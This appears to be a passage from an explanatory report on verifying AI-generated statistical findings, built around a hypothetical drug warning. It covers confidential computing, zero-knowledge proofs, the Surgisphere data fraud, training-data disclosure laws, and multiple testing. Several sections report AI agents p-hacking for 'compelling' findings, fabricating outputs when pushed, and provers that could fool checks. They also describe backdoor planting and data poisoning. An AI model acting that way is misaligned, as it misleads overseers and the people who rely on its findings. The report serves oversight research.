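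At the speed they measured, one of those GPUs would take about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and 2.4 years to repeat them all. Random checks would soon expose widespread cheating, but a few documents may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. A developer could add them in a single step, and random checks would almost certainly miss it. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors who together check the whole run.

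### Trusting the chip

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from everyone, including the machine's owner. In a step called attestation, the chip hashes the program when it starts and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer vouches for. The overseer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. If the program also computes the dataset's commitment as it reads the records, the overseer knows which file it used.

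Confidential computing adds far less overhead for large models than any other method. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that it slowed the training of models with 41 and 43 billion weights on eight GPUs by 10 to 13%. It slowed the running of finished models by 1 to 3% with well-chosen settings. The overseer's work does not grow with the size of the computation, but the overseer has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's isolation. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, assumed the system was secure and tested only its speed.

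Older chips offer less protection. The H100 leaves its own memory and its connections to other GPUs unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which reports that the next generation encrypts both. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), two models processed 18% and 21% fewer tokens per second when the H100 ran in confidential mode. For GPUs without a confidential mode, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a trusted ordinary processor keeps the model's weights, leaves the heavy calculations to the GPU, and repeats random parts of them to check the GPU's work.

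### The count of 72

For the drug warning, a zero-knowledge proof of the count gives the strongest guarantee, since it requires neither an honest second party nor a trustworthy chip. It is also feasible, because counting is much simpler than training. In a general-purpose proof system, each record would need about five equations, two to multiply its three marks and three to confirm that each mark is 0 or 1. The whole file would need about a billion. DeStefano and colleagues put the practical limit for one machine at around 540 million equations, so the network could divide the file into four parts, prove a count for each, and let the overseer add the counts.

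The overseer would then know that exactly 40,000 records in the committed file belong to carriers who took drug A, and that 72 of those show a liver injury. Because the proof covers every record, the model could not leave 32,000 healthy carriers out of the calculation, and the overseer would not need to search the other 199,960,000 records for missing carriers.

All of this applies to the marks as they stood when the network committed to them. If someone had invented 32 of the injuries the day before, the proof would still confirm 72, because that would be the correct count for that file.

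## How can an overseer know the data are genuine?

A forger could fake the warning about drug A by inventing only 32 liver injuries, the whole excess among the carriers. If one patient in a thousand has a liver injury, the database's 200 million records contain about 200,000 injuries, and chance moves that total by several hundred, so 32 more would not stand out. Planting one false file at each of 32 hospitals would not noticeably change any hospital's figures either. Random samples, as shown earlier, would almost certainly miss all 32.

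Learned statistics are vulnerable too. Research in 2025 and 2026 found that a few hundred altered documents can influence a large model, and that the number needed hardly grows with the size of the training corpus.

### The Surgisphere affair

In 2020, two leading medical journals published studies of patient records that hardly anyone had seen. The records belonged to Surgisphere, a small American company that said it collected electronic health records from hospitals around the world. Its founder and chief executive, Sapan Desai, co-authored both studies.

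The first appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 1 May. It covered 8,910 Covid-19 patients in 169 hospitals and reported that heart disease raised the risk of dying in hospital, while two common kinds of blood pressure drug did not. The second appeared in *The Lancet* on 22 May and covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. It examined hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, malaria drugs that many doctors were trying against Covid-19, and reported that patients who received them died about 30% more often and had more heart rhythm problems.

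An April preprint had already used Surgisphere's data to study another drug, the antiparasitic ivermectin. According to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, the preprint gave a death rate of 0.7% for Covid-19 patients who took ivermectin and 18.6% for those who did not.

Within days, the *Lancet* paper led the World Health Organization to pause recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine arm of its Solidarity trial, the British regulator to ask researchers to pause their trials of the drug, and France to change its treatment advice.

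The paper did not name a single contributing hospital or country. James Watson, a statistician at MORU, a tropical medicine research unit in Thailand, took his doubts to a widely read statistics blog, and a group of researchers began examining the published tables. On 28 May they sent the authors and the journal an open letter, which more than 200 people signed, according to MORU. The letter, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (Watson, Adler and colleagues, 2020), listed ten problems. Some concerned the analysis, such as poor adjustment for how ill the patients were, but several suggested that the data themselves were wrong.

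Two of the paper's figures conflicted with public records. It reported more deaths in five Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded in the same period. Its African patients would have made up nearly 25% of the continent's Covid-19 cases and 40% of its deaths, and all of them would have been in hospitals with equipment that could detect brief disturbances of heart rhythm.

Other figures were hard to believe even without outside records to check them against. Patients on different continents were remarkably alike. For instance, the share who received antiviral drugs was between 38.4% and 40.8% on all six continents. The average daily dose of hydroxychloroquine was 100 mg higher than the American regulator recommended, although two-thirds of the patients were in North America.

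The margins of error were also too small. The uncertainty in a comparison of death rates shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of deaths. Watson and colleagues calculated that the interval reported for Australia would have required about twice as many deaths as the paper recorded there, so the interval was about 30% narrower than the data could support.

The researchers also asked the hospitals. Joshua Davis, who headed the Australasian Society for Infectious Diseases, contacted the large Australian hospitals that had treated Covid-19 patients. In an interview in the Menzies School of Health Research's *Major research papers retracted over data controversy*, Watson recalled that none of them had heard of Surgisphere or given it any data. Surgisphere said it had put one Asian hospital under Australia by mistake, and *The Lancet* published a correction.

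When Watson and colleagues asked for the data, Mandeep Mehra, the lead author of both papers, replied that agreements with governments and hospitals "do not allow us to share data". In their letter, they demanded at least hospital-level totals and an independent check of the analysis. Mehra and two co-authors commissioned an independent audit. It was still under way when *The Lancet* issued an expression of concern on 2 June. Surgisphere refused to give the auditors the full dataset, again citing its agreements with clients. The three withdrew the *Lancet* paper on 4 June because they could not get access to the databases, the treatment charity i-Base reported. Desai did not join them. The *New England Journal* paper's authors retracted it the same day, stating that not all of them had had access to the raw data and that no outside auditor could obtain them.

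The problem came to light without any outsider seeing a patient file. The implausible totals raised suspicion, and when the audit failed, the authors had no answer to it. Journals can check totals and request an audit without reading any records, but peer reviewers did neither effectively before publication.

An overseer could try the first test on the drug warning. Suppose that two million people in the database took drug A, and genetic surveys show that 2% of the population carry M. About 40,000 carriers should then have taken the drug, so a reported count of 20,000 or 72,000 would need explaining. The overseer could also require a breakdown by hospital, age and year. That would give more totals to compare, and a forger would have to make them all consistent. The *Lancet* figures were suspicious because they implied improbable things about whole continents, but no outside total is precise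 enough to expose 32 extra injuries.

A refusal to hand over data is also ambiguous, because honest hospital networks do sign agreements that forbid sharing patients' files. The zero-knowledge proofs of the previous section would let an honest network answer questions without breaking such an agreement, so an overseer could reasonably demand these proofs. They would not have settled the doubts about Surgisphere, though, because a company can commit to invented records and prove correct statistics about them.

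A plausible conclusion also does not show that the data behind it are real. On 5 June the investigators of RECOVERY, a large British randomised trial, stopped giving hydroxychloroquine to new patients after finding that it did not reduce deaths, according to *COVID-19 therapeutics*. The *Lancet* paper had also concluded that the drug did not help, but that agreement was not evidence for its figure of 30% more deaths.

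### Tracing data to their source

Provenance is documentation of where data came from and what people did to them afterwards. Its most basic form is a written description. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that everyone who publishes a dataset answer a standard set of questions about it, such as who collected it, what each record represents, and how they selected and cleaned the records.

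A datasheet for the hospital database would list the contributing hospitals and state whether patients who move get a second record. The overseer would still depend on the network for this information, but could check some of it with other people. A list of hospitals in the *Lancet* paper would have let any reader do what Davis did.

Many developers provide little documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. In that survey, only 44.2% of models had a model card, the standard document describing a model.

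When documentation exists, it is often wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their origins and found that the licences listed on popular hosting sites had omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. A licence is a basic fact about where a dataset came from, though an error in it doesn't make a medical statistic false.

Independent auditors can also examine the text if a corpus is public. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and found that the website contributing the most text was Google's patent archive, which includes machine-translated patents. An audit like this can show what a corpus contains and where it came from, but not whether the patients described in a forum post exist. Outsiders can't audit a private corpus this way without the developer's cooperation.

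#### Signed records

A digital signature gives stronger evidence of origin than a description does. In the drug example, it would work as follows:

1. Each hospital creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other.
2. When a doctor completes a file, the hospital's computer hashes the file and uses the private key to sign the hash.
3. The prover gives the overseer the file and its signature. The overseer hashes the file again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

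If anyone changes the file after the hospital signs it, the hash changes and the check fails. The overseer would only have to check 72 signatures to test whether the network forged any of the 72 injuries. Someone who wanted to plant 32 false injuries would then have to steal keys or find accomplices inside the hospitals.

Signatures on separate files don't show whether the prover has left some out. Each hospital could also build a hash tree over all its files every month and sign the root along with the number of files. The overseer could then compare the network's total number of files with the hospitals' signed counts. With 1,000 hospitals, this would take 1,000 signatures a month.

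A valid signature shows that someone with the hospital's key approved that exact file, but not that the diagnosis was right or that the patient exists. The overseer also needs a trustworthy list of which key belongs to which hospital, perhaps from a health ministry. Otherwise a company could invent hospitals, create keys for them and sign everything correctly.

#### Logs of changes

Researchers rarely analyse files exactly as a hospital produced them. They remove names, merge duplicates and convert doctors' notes into codes, and each change breaks the signature. The hospital can solve this problem for names by hashing each field separately with its own random salt, combining the hashes in a tree, and signing the root. The network can then withhold the patient's name, supply only its hash, and still prove that the fields for M, drug A and liver injury are the ones the hospital signed.

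Other changes require a log in which the network records, for each step, the hashes of the input, the program that processed it, and the output. Each output hash must match the next step's input hash, so the steps form a chain from the signed files to the final dataset. An overseer who doubts a step can have someone with access repeat it, or ask for a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. Proof-of-training-data is meant to extend the chain to the model.

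A complete log would show, for example, that a program had changed the gene variant in 32 files. But it wouldn't show whether a step was sensible, so someone still has to read the programs to catch mistakes such as counting patients twice.

C2PA, an industry standard for photographs, video and other media, combines signatures with a history of edits. Ordinary web pages, which supply much of the text that language models learn from, rarely have anything similar. For a learned statistic, an overseer usually has to rely on what the developer discloses.

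### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The obligation has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The fine for breaking the rule is up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

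California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) has required developers of generative AI to post similar documentation since 1 January 2026. The bill lists twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the datasets contain personal information.

Neither law is meant to help anyone check a statistic. In its notice, the Commission describes the summary mainly as a way for copyright holders and others to enforce their rights, and says it should be "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed". The table compares what an overseer would want to know about the drug warning with what each law requires.

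| What the overseer wants to know | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from | Names of large public datasets and the largest scraped websites; no names for licensed data | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| How many records there are | One of three broad ranges for all text together | Number of data points, in general ranges |
| How much each source contributed | Not required | Not required |
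| When the data were collected | Latest date overall, and the period of any web scraping | Period of collection |
| What the developer changed | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why |
| Whether the data match the description | No commitment or access for outsiders | No commitment or access for outsiders |

Suppose the developer licensed all 200 million health records from the hospital network. Under the EU template, it would tick "yes" for licensed data and a box for text. It would not have to name the network or give the number of records. It could report the total amount of text as "1 billion to 10 trillion tokens", a range whose upper limit is 10,000 times its lower limit.

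If the model learned from patients' posts instead, the forum's address would appear in the summary only if the forum was among the top 10% of scraped websites by amount of content. For a small company, the cut-off is the top 5% or 1,000 websites, whichever is fewer. Even if the address were listed, the overseer would not learn how many posts mentioned M or what they reported.

Under the California law, the developer would have to disclose the network as a source or owner of the data, so the overseer would at least know whom to ask. But the law covers only systems for members of the public, which it defines to exclude a hospital's medical staff. A model built solely for hospital doctors might therefore be exempt, even though it is the kind of model that might give the drug warning.

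An overseer could not confirm the warning with either disclosure, but the dates could occasionally rule out an explanation for it. If drug A went on sale in March 2026 and the developer last collected data that January, the model cannot have learned from ordinary patients who took the drug. The warning might still be based on the earlier clinical trials, or be a guess based on similar drugs.

The summaries published so far vary widely. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for them in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded the five documents they found on up to 242 points. The best, for the Swiss model family Apertus, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which may not have been intended as the official summary, scored 33% and 25%. Its answer to a question about whether the company had used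 public data was that Microsoft follows the relevant laws on personal information.

A summary can earn a high grade while disclosing little. Bria AI scored 95% for usefulness with a model trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. The evaluators also graded the documents without inspecting the data described in them. The Commission's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but the notice rules out checking whether particular works were in the training data.

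More developers have complied since then. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gives the count for August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule. Two of the three researchers behind the January assessment work at the lab, which found the pages from Google, Anthropic and Mistral almost by accident. Its later tally in *GPAI Training Transparency* reached 80 summaries, but vagueness and missing information were still problems.

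Regulators can ask for information that the public doesn't see. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. A regulator with such powers might one day ask for a commitment to the training corpus, or for the number of documents that mention a certain drug, but the public templates require neither.

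California's law may not survive in its present form. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged it, and a federal judge refused to suspend it during the case. An appeals court heard xAI's arguments on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

For older models, the developers may not know where all the data came from. The Commission lets them leave gaps in the summary, with an explanation, if the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to recover.

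### When machines write the evidence

Even a corpus of genuine web pages that nobody altered after collection can mislead an overseer about how much evidence there is. Suppose 600 documents describe carriers of M who had a liver injury after taking drug A. This would be a serious warning if each document described a different patient, but if websites had rewritten three case reports 200 times each, the overseer would have evidence about only three patients.

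Statisticians describe this loss with an effective sample size. If n documents fall into groups of m, and documents in the same group have a correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent documents. For perfect copies ρ is 1, so 600 documents in groups of 200 count as three. Weak dependence also does a lot of damage. With ρ at only 0.1, the 600 documents count as about 29.

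People copied one another long before language models existed, and developers routinely remove duplicate pages from training data. Language models make the problem worse because they can easily produce hundreds of differently worded versions of the same claim, and software that looks for matching text will miss many of them. Documents written by one model may also share its mistakes, even if none is a copy of another.

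A false warning could create its own support. Suppose several thousand people read in a model's answers that carriers should avoid drug A, and some of them repeat the advice on forums and health websites. The next model is trained on those pages and produces the warning with more confidence. If a rival company's model was trained on the same pages, it will produce the same warning, and an overseer who consults both will count one mistake as two independent findings.

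Disclosure laws are little help here. The EU template requires developers to report synthetic data that they created for training, or that someone else created for them. It does not require them to report how many scraped pages came from other people's chatbots, and many developers probably do not know. California requires developers to disclose only whether they used synthetic data generation in building the system.

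Signed records would make it easier to count sources instead of pages, since 200 articles about one patient would all trace back to the same hospital file. Without signed records, an overseer with access to the corpus could check whether the link between M and liver injury already appeared in text from before late 2022, when ChatGPT's release brought chatbots into wide use. If drug A is newer than that, no such text will exist.

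## Does the conclusion follow from the statistic?

Suppose every hospital signed its records, nobody added or dropped any, and a cryptographic proof confirms that 72 of the 40,000 carriers had a liver injury. The advice to avoid drug A could still be wrong. The model may have kept searching until it found an excess that arose by chance. The carriers who took the drug may have been sicker to begin with, or the database may not resemble the patients the advice will affect. Another reasonable analysis of the same records might give a different answer.

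### Luck in a large search

If the drug does nothing to carriers, 40 injuries are expected, and the probability of 72 or more is 3.4 in a million. This probability is the p-value, calculated by adding up the Poisson probabilities e⁻⁴⁰ × 40ᵏ/k! for every k from 72 upwards.

Finding 72 injuries when 40 were expected is very persuasive if the model set out to test only drug A with variant M and tested nothing else. But a database with 1,000 drugs and 1,000 gene variants contains a million pairs. Suppose none of the pairs has any effect and each has 40 expected injuries. A model that scanned them all would still find, on average, three or four pairs with at least 72 injuries, and would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one. It could then report a warning about that pair based entirely on genuine records.

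The simplest correction for multiple testing, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With the usual 5% threshold, a result from a single planned test needs 52 injuries to be significant. With a million tests, it needs 79, so 72 would not be enough. The warning passes the corrected threshold if the model tried fewer than about 15,000 pairs.

Some corrections also depend on how many pairs stood out. If 100 of the million pairs had reached 72 injuries, luck would explain only three or four of them, and most of the warnings would deserve attention. If only four had, luck might explain all of them. In either case, the overseer needs a record of everything the model tried.

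If the model can reach the records only by querying the hospital network, the network can log how many comparisons the model makes. It has to count comparisons rather than queries, because one query might return injury rates for 1,000 variants. No such log exists for a statistic the model learned in training, because training exposes it to every association in the corpus at once, and nobody can say how many associations the warning was selected from.

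Even a complete log can understate the search, because the model might have run other tests if the first results had looked different. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured this in coding agents, AI systems that write and run their own analysis code. One agent studied the data from a well-known paper on minimum wages, counted 26 analyses of its own, and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70 to correct for them. When the researchers reran the agent on random subsets of the data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and in at least a quarter of the reruns it chose an analysis not among the original 26. The correction is valid only if someone fixed the list of analyses before seeing the data and the list includes everything the agent might have reported.

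### When the patients differ

Suppose the model did test only one pair, so luck is a poor explanation. The ordinary rate of 0.10% comes from 140,000 carriers who took an older drug, B, for the same illness. The overseer asks the network to split both groups by whether the patients already had liver disease.

| | Drug A: injured / patients | Rate | Drug B: injured / patients | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
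| Earlier liver disease | 64 / 20,000 | 0.32% | 80 / 20,000 | 0.40% |
| No earlier liver disease | 8 / 20,000 | 0.04% | 60 / 120,000 | 0.05% |
| All carriers | 72 / 40,000 | 0.18% | 140 / 140,000 | 0.10% |

Drug A has a higher injury rate than drug B overall but a lower rate in each group, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. Half the carriers on A already had liver disease, compared with one in seven of those on B, perhaps because doctors thought A was gentler. Earlier liver disease is a confounder because it affects both which drug people take and whether they get injured. At drug B's rates for each group, the carriers on A would have had 90 injuries, so the 72 they did have are no sign of harm.

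Debate could help here. A critic can name earlier liver disease as a possible confounder, and the network can prove the extra counts needed to check this without revealing any files.

But the overseer can't tell from the counts alone which comparison to use. If the liver disease came first, the overseer should compare patients within each group. If drug A caused the liver disease, which then led to the injuries, splitting the patients this way would hide real harm. The table could be the same in both cases, so the overseer also needs to know the order of events and something about how the drug works.

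A confounder that nobody recorded is harder to deal with. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding showed that, to explain away a risk ratio R, its links with both the drug and the injury must reach R + √(R(R − 1)), unless a stronger link on one side makes up for a weaker one on the other. The warning's ratio is 1.8, so the threshold is 3. An unrecorded trait could therefore explain the whole excess if it were three times as common among carriers on drug A and tripled the risk of injury, but a trait with weaker links to both could not. An expert can at least judge whether such a trait is plausible.

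A randomised trial would remove the problem by assigning the drugs at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.18%, it would need about 34,000 carriers in each group. Few trials are that large, so people look for rare harms in databases.

### When the database is large but lopsided

In 2021, Valerie Bradley and colleagues compared three surveys of American adults with official figures for how many had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. A survey run through Facebook had about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated the share by 17 percentage points that May. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 responses every two weeks and overestimated it by 14 points. A carefully recruited Axios–Ipsos panel with only about 1,000 responses a week gave reliable estimates.

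By the usual formula, the Facebook survey's margin of error was about 0.2 points. That formula assumes a random sample. Xiao-Li Meng published a more general one in 2018:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the number of people in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the trait being measured. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the data and having the trait. In a random sample, ρ is zero on average and usually tiny. In the Facebook survey it was only about 0.01, but with 250,000 respondents out of about 255 million adults, the square root, √((N − n)/n), is about 32. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the survey was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people.

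Adding more data of the same kind shrinks the reported margin of error much faster than the real error, so a large dataset can make people more confident in a wrong answer. Meng called this the Big Data Paradox. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found it in India too, where a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for one with 2,700. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with a benchmark for vaccination among people aged 18 to 59. The error was too large to be due to chance in 29 surveys, and 24 of those 29 overestimated vaccination.

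The drug warning is very sensitive to this problem because the injuries are rare. Suppose 400,000 carriers take drug A worldwide and 400 of them have a liver injury, exactly the ordinary 0.10%. The database covers 40,000 of these carriers. If injured carriers have an 18% chance of being in it and the others have a 10% chance, the database will contain 72 injuries. In Meng's formula, ρ is then only 0.008. This difference in chances is plausible because people with liver injuries go to hospital. If the comparison group comes from the same hospitals, much of the bias may cancel out, but it won't if the 0.10% comes from a national survey.

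### Same data, different answers

To count liver injuries, someone has to decide which diagnoses qualify, how soon after taking the drug an injury must occur, whether one dose counts as taking it, which patients to exclude, and what to adjust for. With three reasonable options for each of these five choices, there are 243 possible analyses, and the model reported only one of them.

Studies of human researchers show how much such choices matter. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) recounts that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, nearly three times the odds.

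*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes a brain imaging study in which 70 teams received scans of 108 people and tested nine yes-or-no hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, who ran the study, found that 84% of teams reported a significant result for one hypothesis, about 6% did for each of three others, and between 21% and 37% did for each of the remaining five. On average, one team in five disagreed with the majority.

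Some of this disagreement may be avoidable, since Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, attribute part of it to three pitfalls in how teams analyse data. But an overseer who receives a single number can't tell whether it came from a mistake, a reasonable choice, or a choice someone made because of the result it gave.

### AI agents as analysts

Experiments have since repeated these studies with AI agents. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), 86% of agent analyses of the football data concluded that there was bias, compared with 76% of the human reports. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents six hypotheses to test on about 7 billion rows of stock market data, far more than anyone could read. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell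 by 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation between agents on that hypothesis.

Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers criticise the reports and the agents revise them, but the spread of estimates hardly changed. Showing every agent the five top-rated reports brought many estimates closer together, mostly because the agents imitated those reports. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. An overseer should therefore give little weight to agreement among agents that have seen one another's work.

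An AI agent's instructions can also change its conclusion. Bertran and colleagues ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets with four AI models. Some agents received neutral instructions, some were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and others were told to search for support. The share of agents that called the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most supportive instructions. Describing the hypothesis as plausible, without further encouragement, had a modest effect. An AI auditor that read the full transcripts rejected a third of the runs, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

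Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that a belief alone could be enough to change an agent's conclusion. They told agents to analyse the data rigorously but gave some a pro-immigration outlook and others an anti-immigration one. The two groups reached opposing conclusions about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, even after the researchers had shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. Across four research questions, 86% of the agents' reports passed an AI review for major errors. Panels of three human experts checked 40 reports, and a majority of the panel approved 31 of them.

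That effect seems to have faded in newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues had used. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned outlook.

The newer models still searched for significance when asked for a compelling result. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any of nine outcomes, and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". A test chosen in advance would give a false positive 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. Many agents mentioned a correction for multiple tests in their reports, but none returned the corrected p-value as the main finding.

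Behaviour also depended on the task. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most significant of about 30 results, because that would overstate the evidence. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents first judged correctly that certain analyses were impossible. When the prompt pushed them to confirm the published results, they made up plausible outputs, partly from numbers in the original papers. A proof of the computation would expose invented outputs, but it would not show that an agent had picked a real calculation from dozens.

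These experiments varied the agents' instructions but not their rewards. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 became more sensitive to its grader during training, which gives some reason to expect that rewards matter too. A model trained on the approval of doctors who like clear warnings may produce compelling findings without being asked to.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration is the standard defence against this kind of selection. Researchers publish their hypothesis and method of analysis before they see the data, and readers can later check whether they kept to the plan. Physicists use a related technique, blind analysis, which hides the result until the method is final. A model could preregister by sending the overseer a hash of its plan, with a timestamp from an independent server.

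Preregistration can constrain a model's analysis only if the model hasn't already seen the data. The timestamp shows when the model filed the plan but not what it knew at the time. If the model has already scanned the 200 million records, it can "predict" an excess of liver injuries among carriers who take drug A, specify the analysis that gives 72, and pass its own test.

The overseer could hold back a random half of the patients before the model sees any data. The model would explore the first half and register one claim, which the network would then test on the second. The held-back half would include about 20,000 carriers on drug A, and at the ordinary rate of 0.1% we would expect 20 injuries among them. A count of 29 or more would occur about 3% of the time if the carriers' true rate were the ordinary one, and about 90% of the time if it were 0.18%.

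But exploring only half the data makes the search harder. A true rate of 0.18% would typically produce 36 injuries in the first half. In a scan of a million pairs, about 800 pairs would reach that number by luck alone. The model would have no good way to choose which one to register, and if it registered them all, the network would have to correct for 800 tests. The method works better if the model has another reason to suspect drug A, such as a known effect on the liver. The method addresses only luck and selective analysis, because both halves share the same confounders and lopsided coverage.

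Gunsilius and colleagues developed a way to correct an agent's result afterwards. They reset the agent and rerun it on many random subsets of the data. For each subset, they record whether the original analysis looks at least as significant as it did at first, and whether the agent chooses it again. If the agent is λ times as likely as usual to choose the analysis when it looks that significant, they multiply its p-value by λ. For GPT-6-Luna on the minimum-wage data, λ was 1.72, which raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. In the simulated trials with no effect, the method cut false positives from 98% to about 5%. But when the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the method detected an effect in only about half of the trials, while a test chosen in advance would have detected one in 79%.

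The correction assumes that the agent reports its analysis truthfully and that a reset erases what it learned from the data. An untrusted prover may violate either assumption. A model whose weights already contain the link between M and liver injury might choose the same analysis on every subset. Then λ would be 1, and the method would detect no selection to correct.

### Running every reasonable analysis

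An overseer can ask for all the reasonable analyses instead of trying to control which one the model picks. Researchers call this a multiverse analysis. In the drug example, the network would run all 243 versions of the count, and the overseer would see how many support the warning.

Gao and Xiao built a system that does this with AI agents and applied it to ten published papers:

1. One agent reproduces the paper's main result, and another lists every choice the researchers could have made differently.
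2. A separate agent rejects invalid options and fixes the statistical test before anyone has an estimate.
3. Another agent runs every remaining combination, and a reviewer checks its code.

The system reproduced the main result of all ten papers, so their calculations were sound. But the conclusions often did not hold in the 1,755 alternative analyses. For two papers, no valid analysis gave a significant result in the published direction, and for only two did more than half of the analyses of the main outcome give one. For one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of analyses that used the paper's definition of the outcome and in 2% that used another. The median cost was $56 per paper, which is low enough to check important warnings routinely.

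This remedy is more useful than preregistration when the model has already seen the data, because it no longer matters which analysis the model prefers. But the overseer has to keep the model from writing the list of analyses, because a model that knows the results could fill it with near copies of favourable analyses and dismiss unfavourable ones as invalid. A second model could write the list, but if both learned from the same corpus, it may know the results too. Models can also share blind spots. In Gao and Xiao's experiment with market data, none of the 150 agents used a method that 58% of human teams had chosen.

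The multiverse also cannot show whether the original search result was luck. If M and drug A stood out from a million pairs only by chance, most of the 243 analyses would still show an excess, because they would all count largely the same injured patients. An unrecorded confounder or a lopsided database would affect every analysis too.

The learned warning has no original analysis to vary. The overseer could ask independent researchers to write one and run it on the records of patients treated after the model's training data ended, which the model cannot have seen.

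## How does large-scale science check results from data nobody can read?

Several sciences already rely on statistics from data that nobody can read. Particle physics is the extreme case, because its experiments discard nearly all of their data within about a second.

### Discarding almost everything

At the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second inside the ATLAS detector. Storing one crossing takes about 1.5 megabytes, so storing them all would take 60 terabytes every second. A system called the trigger selects which ones to keep. *The ATLAS Trigger System* (Toffolin, 2026) describes its two stages. Custom electronics first filter the crossings using coarse measurements from parts of the detector, and pass on about 100,000 a second. Some 60,000 processor cores then reconstruct these in more detail, typically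 in 300 milliseconds, and save about 3,000 a second.

The trigger permanently discards the other 99.99% of collisions. An overseer is in a similar position when a model sorts 200 million records and nobody looks at the ones it sets aside. Physicists accept the loss because they fix the trigger's rules before the data arrive and can measure how often those rules reject something worth keeping.

One way to measure this is to run new rules without acting on their decisions. *Highlights from ATLAS* (2010) describes a "monitoring mode" from the detector's early days, in which the software only recorded what it decided. The detector also saves a small random share of crossings whatever the trigger decides. Known particles provide another test. A Z boson can decay into two electrons, and one of them is enough to make the trigger save the crossing, so physicists can count how often the trigger would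 have recognised the other. Crossings hit by a computer failure go into a separate stream for later recovery, so faults don't remove data unnoticed.

These tests work for kinds of collision that physicists can describe in advance. If a new particle left traces that no rule covers, the trigger could reject every collision that produced it, and the random share would be far too small to reveal a particle so rare. A model that filters health records could pass similar tests on known injuries and still miss an unfamiliar one.

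### Simulations and hidden answers

To recognise a new particle, physicists need to know what their data would look like without it. They simulate collisions and how the resulting particles pass through the detector, so that simulated events have the same form as real ones.

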